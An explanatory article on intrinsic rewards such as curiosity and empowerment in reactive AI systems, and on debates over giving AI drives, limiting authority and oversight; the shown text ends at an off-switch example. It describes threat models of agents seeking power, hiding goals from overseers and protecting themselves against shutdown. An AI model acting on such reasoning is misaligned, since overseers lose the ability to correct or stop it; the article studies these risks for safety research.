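# Safety consequences of giving reactive AI systems intrinsic motivation

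## What intrinsic motivation and reactivity mean

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a reward that a system computes from its own experience and receives whether or not it makes progress on the task its designers set. The reward might be for meeting something new, for predicting its surroundings better than before, or for having more ways to affect them. A reactive system acts only when an input arrives and pursues nothing between inputs. The usual example is a chatbot that answers a question and then stops. Researchers disagree about whether adding intrinsic motivation to a reactive system would make it more dangerous, partly because both terms are ambiguous. "Intrinsic motivation" covers at least half a dozen formulas, only some of which give rewards that shrink to zero as training goes on. "Reactive" conflates four properties that a system can have or lack independently.

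### Rewards from outside and from within

Most work on intrinsic motivation belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns the step a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates its effect with a short line of squares, where reaching the last square earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the final move has any value. With γ = 1, every move is equally good, because the agent can still reach the goal later. With γ = 0.9, a sooner reward is worth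 more, so the agent takes the shortest path.

The score for doing the designers' task is the extrinsic reward, and it is often sparse. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player crosses rooms full of traps, rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. An agent that tries moves at random may never meet one, and then it has nothing to learn from. The common remedy is a second term:

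r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here r_int is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward that designers add during training so that the agent tries unfamiliar things. According to *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), designers usually train the agent on the sum but measure its performance on the extrinsic part alone. β has no natural size because the two terms come in different units. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used a β of 0.05 for Atari games, while *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) reports reasonable results with a β of one million.

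The idea comes from psychology, where Daniel Berlyne argued in 1960 that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity are enough to trigger exploration, without food or any other external reward. People's curiosity about a particular thing also ends once they learn what they wanted to know. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, a survey by Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), reports that machine learning has hardly explored this property.

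### The main intrinsic rewards

The simplest version counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

so a first visit to a room pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics: uncertainty about an average shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of observations, and the bonus therefore follows how little the agent knows about a place. Plain counting breaks down when no state ever recurs exactly, as with images on a screen. Bellemare and colleagues got round this with pseudo-counts. They trained a model that gives each image a probability and looked at how far that probability rises after one more sight of the image. If it goes from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 corresponds to about nine earlier visits, and a jump from 0.10 to 0.50 to almost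 none. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With this bonus, Bellemare and colleagues had an agent that made its way through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level within 50 million frames.

A second family pays for surprise. The agent carries a model f that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and action, and the reward is the size of the mistake:

r_int = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

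When the model predicts the next state with probabilities q, the reward is −log q(s′ | s, a), so less expected outcomes give larger rewards. A robot that has never pushed a swing door gets a large reward the first time the door swings back at it and very little the twentieth time. But practice can't remove prediction errors caused by chance, so an agent can get stuck watching random static, which is known as the "noisy TV" problem.

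Random network distillation keeps the idea of prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set up two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's own observations x to copy the target's output, and the bonus is its remaining error:

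r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network's outputs are meaningless in themselves, but the predictor's error in copying them indicates novelty, because a network copies well on inputs like those it has trained on and badly on others. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with a second digit. The more examples of the second digit they included, the lower the error on new examples of it. The prediction problem is also deterministic, since the target always gives the same output for the same observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus rose sharply when the agent first handled a torch. An agent trained on this bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and the best agent trained on both the bonus and extrinsic reward often found 22.

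One can also pay for improvement instead of error. If the model's error on some event is e_n before a new observation and e_(n+1) after it, learning progress is

r_int = e_n − e_(n+1)

Information gain is the version stated in terms of beliefs. Write q(h) for the probability the agent gives hypothesis h before an observation and p(h) for the probability afterwards. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far the beliefs have moved:

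r_int = Σ p(h) · log₂ [p(h)/q(h)]

Suppose an agent is rewarded for how much it learns, and thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair or has two heads. A toss that lands tails proves the coin is fair and earns the agent exactly 1 bit, while a first toss that lands heads earns about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, further tosses earn nothing, whereas a reward for surprise would still give 1 bit for every toss. Machine-learning researchers unfortunately call both kinds of reward "curiosity", although they differ even in this simple case.

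Empowerment has to do with control. It is the amount of influence that the agent's possible actions have over what it will observe n steps later:

r_int = max I(A; O), taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences A

A is a sequence of n actions, and O is the observation that follows. The mutual information I(A; O) is the number of bits by which seeing O reduces uncertainty about A. When outcomes are deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. An agent in a hall with four doors leading to different places, and time to go through one, has 2 bits of empowerment. An agent in a locked cell has zero empowerment if nothing it does changes what it sees.

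Homeostatic reward, finally, pays for reducing a need. The designer picks an internal quantity h, such as battery charge, and a set point h*, and defines the need as the distance D(h) = |h − h*|. Then

r_int = D(h_t) − D(h_(t+1))

If a robot's set point is 80 per cent battery charge, it receives a reward of 20 for charging from 30 to 50 per cent and a penalty of 20 for charging from 80 to 100 per cent.

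*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses an invented machine to show how differently these formulas can behave. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display on, and it responds to button presses with digits in random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. Anyone who wanted to learn about the machine would choose inspection. But the visit-count reward favours play on any run of 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Prediction error favours play because nobody can predict the colours, and empowerment favours it because the agent's presses change the digit, which gives one bit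 of empowerment whenever the display is on. Information gain does better if it is summed without discounting over a finite set of possible worlds, because it then rises with every real improvement in the evidence an agent collects. The paper also shows that other forms of information gain fail on this machine.

These results hold for agents that maximise each reward perfectly, and a trained network may fall well short of that. They are still a good reason to check before applying a finding about one intrinsic reward to another. Evidence that empowerment leads an agent to gather options, for instance, is little help in predicting the effects of a reward based on visit counts.

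### A bonus in training, or a drive in use

When the intrinsic reward operates matters more for safety than its formula. Developers usually train an agent on the combined reward, freeze its network weights and deploy the resulting policy. After that, r_int no longer drives learning or steers behaviour, though it helped the agent find things in training that it would otherwise have missed. A drive is an intrinsic reward, or a learned disposition like one, that still guides behaviour after training. Developers can create one deliberately by letting the deployed system keep learning from the intrinsic reward or by having it plan ahead to earn more of it. They can also end up with an unwanted drive if the policy itself has learned to seek novelty during training.

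Never Give Up is a well-documented case of that second route. With most earlier bonuses, novelty wore off, the bonus vanished and extrinsic reward took over. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues thought this a defect, because an agent might need to come back to a familiar place to find what lay beyond it. They gave their agent a memory that empties at the start of every game, so that a room it has entered thousands of times can pay as much as a brand-new one. The bonus therefore never goes away, and the learned policy "will always be partially driven by it". They add that the exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off", because the network's estimates of value have absorbed it. (They mean the exploring. The agent does not resist shutdown.)

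"Never Give Up: Learning Directed Exploration Strategies" describes a single network trained with a range of weights β on the exploration bonus, from zero up to a maximum. The network takes β as an input, so setting it to zero gives an agent that pursues only the task reward. The method doubled the base agent's performance on the hard-exploration Atari games. Even a bonus that never fades during training therefore need not drive the agent's behavior in use, provided that someone foresaw the problem and included β = 0 in training.

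*An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes keeping β constant throughout training as the common choice, with decaying schedules and families of policies as alternatives. A constant β does no harm if r_int itself shrinks, as it does with some formulas. Count-based bonuses shrink as visit counts rise. For information gain, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that the bonus converges to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. Prediction error shrinks only where the world is predictable. Empowerment need not shrink, because an agent that knows everything about its world still has more control in some places than in others. A homeostatic reward stops at the set point and returns as soon as, for example, the agent's battery runs down.

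*Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* reports that its intrinsic term, which in theory should go to zero, could stay above zero "for a very long time" in robot experiments because the robot's model of the task never became accurate enough. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

One argument for giving a system a drive comes from *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, in which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that a system can keep becoming more generally capable only if exploration never stops. Their example is a virtual assistant that learns from a fixed body of text and soon falls behind changes in news, shops and language. They do not test their argument experimentally. The exploration they call for is a search for new training data, and they allow that the designers might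 do the searching instead of the system. Exploration could therefore continue forever without the deployed assistant having any drive.

If an agent does something harmful while the bonus is on, the harm may disappear when the bonus is removed, so an experiment that only observes the agent with the bonus on cannot show whether it has a drive. Deleting r_int from the code does not show that the disposition has gone either, because that requires testing the trained policy.

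### Four properties of a reactive system

The word "reactive" needs similar treatment. When people call a system reactive they usually have in mind one or more of the following:

- **Trigger:** a person starts each run.
- **Memory:** nothing carries over from one run to the next.
- **Objective:** the system has no aim of its own, and whatever it works towards comes with the input and lapses when the run ends.
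- **Permission:** the system has no standing authority to act, so that somebody must approve anything it does beyond producing an answer.

If a timer or an incoming email starts the system instead of a person, it will sometimes run when nobody has asked it to. A system without memory can carry out a plan that needs two runs only if the plan is stored elsewhere, such as in a file, or if the system comes up with it again. A drive removes the need for a user to supply the objective. A goal that a user writes once and leaves in force is a borderline case, because it came from the user but nobody supplies it again for later runs. The system's permissions determine how much any of this can affect the world outside the machine.

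Some ordinary software lacks one or more of these properties. A script that backs up a company's files every night has no human trigger and has full permission to act, but nobody worries about its aims. A chatbot that keeps notes about its user has memory but is otherwise reactive. A coding agent that a programmer starts in the evening, with access to the company's servers, can do a lot of damage by morning, even if somebody else set its objective and it remembers nothing from the day before. The Never Give Up agent, by contrast, has something like an aim of its own when β is above zero, but researchers start its games, its record of the rooms it has visited empties between games, and it can only press the buttons of an Atari console.

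Adding intrinsic motivation to a reactive system therefore changes one of four properties. Building an always-on agent, which has memory and standing goals and runs repeatedly on timers or events, changes several at once, so if the agent misbehaves, working out which change was responsible takes some care.

### Are language-model agents curious?

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

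p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which are fixed by training. Software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and calls the function again until the answer is complete. Nothing then runs until the user replies. The conversation does not change the weights, and the model has no access to earlier conversations unless the software adds them to the text. This is why people call a model answering a prompt reactive. In its plainest form, such a model seems to have all four properties, although the claim that it has no objective is weaker than the other three, because one can see from the code that nothing runs between prompts but not which dispositions training has left in the weights.

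A language-model agent puts the same function in a loop. The model writes a command, software executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. Such an agent can search a website or run a series of experiments, and it appears to explore. In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that it explores by random sampling and is not curious. Coauthor Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards for prediction error and learning progress in the early 1990s. To make an agent try more things, developers can raise the temperature, which makes the draws more random, take the best of many answers, search a tree of possible continuations, or retrieve documents. These methods change how the software samples the distribution or what text the model sees, but they don't change the function itself. In the paper's terms, the agent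 therefore explores at the level of interaction but does not adapt at the level of the model.

Amayuelas and colleagues would keep the word for systems that meet four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended work:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output do not count.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode, because of what the system observes in it.
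3. The system chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once.
5. The system itself decides what to investigate.

Their example compares two agents studying a new material. The sampling agent generates a range of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. The curious agent keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them. It then revises its hypotheses and uses the revised ones in the next round.

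Much of what is now called curiosity fails this standard. One training method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards a model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability. That reward depends on the model's own output and not on the world, so the method fails the first condition. Voyager stores a growing library of skills as program code, but it doesn't score predictions about the environment, so it has no way to choose an action for what the action would teach. AlphaEvolve improves programs against a score that people choose. A few systems meet more of the conditions. WorldLLM keeps a set of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment responds and picks actions where those hypotheses predict badly. It meets the first four conditions without any change to the model's weights. AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth, since it chooses its own questions, though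 only about datasets that people give it. The thesis in the paper's title therefore holds for most current agents, but not all.

The main objection is that language models do learn within a conversation. Their predictions improve as results accumulate in the text, which earlier research has described as a kind of implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that such learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that it fails the third and fourth because nothing steers the agent towards informative actions and whatever it has learned is lost when the text leaves the context window. Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that this change happens across training runs, too late to help the agent revise its view of what it has just seen.

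The first of these replies concedes more than the slogan about a fixed distribution suggests, because the argument now depends mostly on the third condition. Whether a trained model prefers informative actions is a factual question about that model, and the design of the software around it can't settle it. Where the relevant computation might be happening inside the network, the paper says curiosity should be judged undemonstrated rather than absent. It proposes testing whether the agent, offered actions of similar value for the task, prefers the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears when the intrinsic signal is removed. However, the paper's own verdicts are based on published designs, not on this test.

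A fixed function can still have a drive. The Never Give Up agent's weights can be frozen like a language model's, and with β above zero it will still look for rooms it has not yet entered in that game. The argument establishes only that most language-model agents have no component whose job is to seek information. If they behave as though they wanted something, the cause must be their trained weights or the instructions they received.

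Amayuelas and colleagues want the field to make closing the gap a research programme. Two of their conditions bear directly on reactivity: the agent must retain what it learns beyond its context window, which gives it memory, and decide for itself what to investigate, which gives it an objective that nobody assigned. Its developers and users would still decide who starts its runs and what it may do during them.

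## Three views on giving AI systems drives of their own

People who work on AI disagree about whether to build systems that choose their own objectives. One camp would build AI without drives, limited to making predictions or carrying out set tasks. Another would deliberately give AI a drive, believing that an AI with a stake in people's freedom, or a fascination with people, would protect them. A third camp thinks this choice matters less than it seems because people are turning reactive systems into agents anyway. It would focus instead on restricting what AI may do and checking what it does.

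### Leaving drives out

The most detailed plan for AI without drives is Scientist AI, which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio is now developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the affordances to answering questions. By their argument, removing one of the three should be enough to prevent most such dangers, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

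A system has a goal, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. An agent that maximises intrinsic rewards for novelty, learning or control would also have goals, since it would prefer outcomes that bring more reward.

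Scientist AI, which Bengio compares to a "selfless idealized and platonic scientist", has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Each question has exactly one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have. The system also keeps no memory between questions.

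One could also build an artificial scientist around curiosity. In Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, the reward is learning progress, so the agent comes to act in ways that reveal new regularities. Both kinds of scientist can use the same formula. The information that an experiment e should yield is

EIG(e) = Σ p(o | e) · D(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and D(o) is the information gain if o occurs. For the coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, tails has a 0.25 chance and gives 1 bit, while heads has a 0.75 chance and gives about 0.08, so a toss should yield about 0.31 bits. A curious agent tosses the coin because learning earns it a reward. Scientist AI reports that a toss is worth 0.31 bits, and people decide whether to make it.

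This difference matters more when the experiments are costly or dangerous. Extra instruments, more computing power and a longer working life would help a curious agent learn, so one that plans far enough ahead has a reason to obtain them. Scientist AI gets no reward when an experiment goes ahead. Its designers would use outcomes simulated by the world model to train a separate program to propose informative experiments, and a guardrail would screen the proposals for danger. Bengio and colleagues note that the search for informative experiments could still turn up ways of tampering with the source of the information, and they would exclude such experiments from consideration.

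The usual objection to question-answering AI is that accuracy can itself become a goal. A system rewarded for long-run accuracy could do well by making the world easier to predict. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, respond by restricting the training. Developers may not reward or penalise the system, or choose which version to keep, based on how its answers affect the world. If they later record those effects, they can use them only as ordinary data for a new training run. The training text also separates what people say from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is included as evidence that the company said so, leaving open whether the product is safe. The aim is a system that can explain people's goals without adopting them.

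Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is probably tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose that to harm 100 people, a chatbot must send each of them 100 crucial messages, and the predictor guarding it must wrongly approve all 10,000. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent, and a single blind spot about psychological harm could cause thousands of them. The theorem does not assume independence, but how much reassurance it offers depends on the values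 of C and R, and the paper acknowledges that R has not been proven small for any specific scenario.

The proof also doesn't cover what people build with the predictor. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and proposes having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each question or answer and block the risky ones. It also proposes laws and treaties to deal with people who remove this guardrail.

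Eric Drexler takes a similar position but starts from how engineers develop software. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler does not object to curiosity in training. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires human-like exploration, but argues that developers can put the resulting skills into products with limited tasks. Just as a car designed for racing has no room for a busload of passengers, a product optimised for its task should lose abilities it does not need.

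Drexler's plan therefore allows an exploration bonus during training but doesn't need the system to have a drive once it is in use. The plan relies on developers noticing when the bonus has left a drive in the trained system, as happened with the Never Give Up agent. Drexler also warns that human-like learning carries special risks. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going for as long as possible.

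Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, worries instead that people will believe AI is conscious and campaign for its rights (*Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, 2025). He lists intrinsic motivation as one of eight ingredients for an AI that would give this impression, along with memory, a sense of self and autonomy. He says complex reward functions could make an AI look as though it had desires to satisfy, and names curiosity as the obvious first one. In an opinion piece in The Japan Times (2025), he adds that planning and goal-setting would strengthen the impression. He says the individual ingredients "aren't negatives per se", but he objects to combining them into an AI that passes for a person.

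Suleyman and Bengio disagree about where drives come from. Suleyman says seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident, because developers would first have to build in memory, motivation and goals. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training already gives models goals, because they learn first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to please them. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a system can develop a drive even if its developers leave out intrinsic reward.

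### Choosing a good drive

An AI that only answers questions will not help anyone who does not think to ask. A household robot should move out of someone's way, or warn them about a hot stove, without being told. No one could write a rule for every such case, which is one attraction of a general motive.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, two researchers on empowerment, proposed using it to replace Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's fictional robots may not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. They must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and protect themselves unless that breaks either of the other two. A robot would have to understand what people mean by words such as "harm" to follow these laws. Salge and Polani's 2017 paper, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, substitutes three quantities that a robot could in principle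 calculate. With A for possible actions, O for later observations, and H and R for the human and the robot, they are:

- **Human empowerment**, max I(A_H; O_H), which protects the person.
- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment**, max I(A_H; O_R), which keeps the robot responsive to what the person does.
- **Robot empowerment**, max I(A_R; O_R), which keeps the robot in working order.

If a robot parks in front of two of the four doors in a hall, the empowerment of the person inside drops from 2 bits to 1. A robot designed to preserve human empowerment will therefore move, even without information about where the person wants to go. Injury also lowers empowerment, because an injured person can do less. Salge and Polani demonstrated the idea in simple simulated scenes as a proof of principle. Just as Asimov ranked his laws, a designer who uses empowerment must decide which quantity takes priority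 when they conflict. A robot that put its own empowerment first would be the kind of machine Bengio fears.

Jacob Cannell's more ambitious argument starts from what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals will tend to pursue similar things at first, because knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any long-term goal. This usually worries researchers, because it suggests that a capable AI would seek power whatever its final goal. Cannell thinks it is also good news. He reasons that if people's long-term goals depend on the same few resources, an AI can serve those goals just by increasing people's power to pursue them, without learning each person's values in detail.

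He also thinks the design change is small. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, locate itself in each one and choose the plan that left it with the most influence. An altruistic AI would do the same calculation for the people in those futures. Cannell cites evolution as support. Reproduction is too far off for a young animal to plan for, so animals evolved drives that roughly track empowerment, including curiosity, play and a desire for status.

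Cannell corrects one flaw in the usual definition, which measures an agent's influence over what it will observe. An agent could score well by standing in front of a mirror or, in a text-based world, by using a command that repeats whatever it types. He would instead measure the agent's influence over the state of the world.

Critics answered that people want more than options. A tourist on a submarine trip gives up most of their options, a protester tied to a tree gives up nearly all of them, and anyone who spends money gives up the other things it could have bought. An AI motivated solely by empowerment would discourage all three. One critic imagined a machine that scrambles a person's every action and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. This person would have enormous influence but no way to bring about anything they wanted.

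Cannell replies that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people value. For the short term, he thinks an AI should learn people's wishes more directly, which he considers an easier problem. He adds that some conflicts disappear when the AI plans far enough ahead. Critics doubt that anyone can draw the line between short and long term. An AI with too short a horizon protects trivial options, and one with too long a horizon never lets people spend their savings. Cannell also accepts that an AI of this kind would stop a person from ending their life, and he considers that the right result.

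These replies weaken the proposal's original appeal, which was that an AI would not need a detailed model of human values. The AI now needs one for everyday choices, along with a rule for when to use it. Cannell himself also points out that the altruistic and the selfish AI would both begin by gathering resources and improving themselves, so their early behaviour might not show which one the developers had built.

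When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be maximally curious and would try to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity because he thought people were more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system. Schmidhuber had also predicted that AI would be fascinated by people and protective of them. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats his argument as a case study in how hard it is to see the world from an alien perspective.

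Whether Musk is right depends partly on what he means by curiosity, and he gave no formula. An agent rewarded for surprise would be rewarded for watching random static as readily as for watching people. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, it would gain from studying people only while its predictions about them were still improving. Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay that looks forward to curious AIs with goals of their own, expects most of them to be more interested in other things than in life, and some to stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it. A defender of Musk could answer that a civilisation keeps producing new things to learn about, so a curious AI would lose by destroying it. But an AI could be interested in people without having goodwill towards them, much as biologists keep mice in cages because they find them interesting.

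xAI kept understanding the universe as its stated mission, but its risk management framework of August 2025 takes a more conventional approach to loss of control. It tests how often the company's models lie.

Yann LeCun would build in several drives and fix them permanently. He described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he published in 2022 while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the system chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost:

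C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost of a state s. The designers set this cost, and training cannot change it. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. A designer might make the intrinsic cost low when a robot has a full battery, meets something new or is near happy people, and high when it is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. LeCun regards this as safer than training a model to behave well, because the guardrails are part of the objective the system minimises.

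A fixed objective can still be the wrong one. If the designers forget something that matters, the system will ignore it every time it plans. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the best strategy for a reward-maximising agent, where feasible, is to protect itself and take over the mechanism that delivers the reward. The same would apply to an agent that minimises a cost. LeCun has compared writing objectives for machines to writing laws for people and companies, which societies correct as problems appear. Correcting objectives this way works if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

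### Limiting authority

Bengio and LeCun disagree about drives, but both consider the design of a system's objectives central to safety. Others doubt that a system without its own drives will stay passive for long. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but does not drive the car. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers will have strong reasons to turn such tools into agents.

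Part of Branwen's argument is that companies that stop requiring a person to approve every AI output will tend to outcompete those that keep the requirement. Waiting for approval slows the system down, and the approval adds less as the system improves. In high-frequency share trading, for example, no human could keep up.

An agent can be better than a tool even at a tool's own work, such as prediction. A system that chooses which data to collect can learn more from a thousand examples than one that receives a thousand at random. It can also choose which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, or which settings to use in its own training. So even someone who only wants accurate predictions has a reason to build a system that acts. This argument is close to the case for curiosity, since rewarding learning progress is one way to make a system choose useful data. But the argument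 doesn't show that the finished system needs a drive, because the exploration can end when training does.

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the economic argument. They say competition pushes companies and countries to select more autonomous AI, and hope that a useful non-agentic alternative would make it easier to agree on limits. They dispute the argument about learning, because Scientist AI could work out which experiments are informative and leave people to run them. Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company that buys a translation service gains nothing if the translator also has plans of its own. This is a fair reply to the claim that markets demand AI with open-ended goals, but Branwen's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Companies can hand over authority one approval at a time, for ordinary tasks, without ever deciding to create an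 independent agent.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe this trend without sorting systems into tools and agents. They treat agency as a matter of degree that tends to rise with four characteristics:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
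- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if it had a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another, or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and chooses the papers itself. Chan and colleagues do not call a factory robot agentic, even though it may run unattended for long periods, because it affects only the product it is making. None of the four characteristics requires an intrinsic reward, and a system could have all of them to a high degree and still act only when prompted.

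Training can also increase the agency of a system that only makes predictions. Chan and colleagues point to research on algorithms that predict users' interests. Such an algorithm may learn to change those interests if doing so improves its score more than modeling users better would. Scientist AI's training rules are meant to prevent this, but commercial recommenders normally do learn from how people respond to their recommendations.

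Some critics object that calling software an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues reply that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and that companies can likewise be held responsible for their AI. They chose the word "agent" to challenge the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. The harms they expect include delayed effects across whole societies and a few people gaining more power.

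The arguments of Branwen and of Chan and colleagues suggest where to put controls, though neither source designs a full set. If much of the danger comes from letting a system act without human intervention, safety depends on which actions it may take without approval, who can stop it and who answers for the results. These questions arise whether or not the system has a drive. *AI Safety* treats such controls as a complement to Scientist AI. When an agent proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor can forecast the consequences while other, partly independent controls check for anything it missed.

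Bengio and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that oversight is enough. An agent that has its own goals but is still weaker than its overseers would do best to hide those goals until it could act on them. Defenders of oversight can reply that limits on an agent's authority do not depend on its honesty. An agent with no access to a company's bank account cannot empty it by lying about its intentions, though it might persuade someone to grant access.

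Branwen's own argument raises a harder problem for this approach. The competition that leads companies to turn tools into agents also leads them to loosen limits on those agents, because every limit adds delay and expense. Oversight then needs support from outside the company. Chan and colleagues similarly write that responsibility should extend beyond individual developers to company culture and economic incentives. If oversight depends on outside support, it has the same weakness as Scientist AI, which also needs laws to stop people from removing its guardrails.

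### The factual disputes

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much usefulness to give up for safety. But much of it depends on six questions of fact:

1. **Do curiosity and empowerment lead an agent to seek power?** Bengio expects almost any goal to do so in a capable enough agent. Cannell agrees, and wants the AI to seek power on people's behalf. Musk's proposal is safe only if curiosity is an exception, or if a powerful curious AI would still leave people alone.
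2. **Do agents chase exploration rewards at the expense of the task?** LeCun's design adds several drives together in one cost, so it works only if designers can stop any one of them from crowding out the rest.
3. **Can designers make a drive safe by capping it or tying it to people's interests?** Salge, Polani and Cannell need the second method to work outside simple simulations.
4. **What do exploration bonuses do to language models in training?** Drexler would expect better skills without new goals. A bonus that left a lasting disposition behind would count against him.
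5. **Do language-model agents start things without an added drive?** Suleyman thinks developers would have to design the motivation in. Bengio thinks imitation and training for approval can supply it unasked.
6. **How much safety does waiting for a prompt give?** Scientist AI depends on answering one question at a time and remembering nothing in between. Branwen and Chan and colleagues give reasons to think that a system can wait for instructions and still do a great deal of harm once it has them.

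## Do curiosity and empowerment lead an agent to seek power?

An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to seek power in almost any environment, because empowerment measures its control. Curiosity gives an agent a reason to seek power only while it has something left to learn and more control would help it learn. Apart from a small example that quantifies this difference, most of the evidence consists of theorems and arguments about ideal agents, and several of them apply less directly to intrinsic rewards than they seem to.

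### A robot and its off switch

A robot on a large square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put, and it observes only its own position. Away from the edges, it can reach 13 cells in two steps: the one it stands on, the four next to that, and eight more at a distance of two. Since the result of every move is certain, its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only six cells, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Once someone switches it off, only one outcome remains, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

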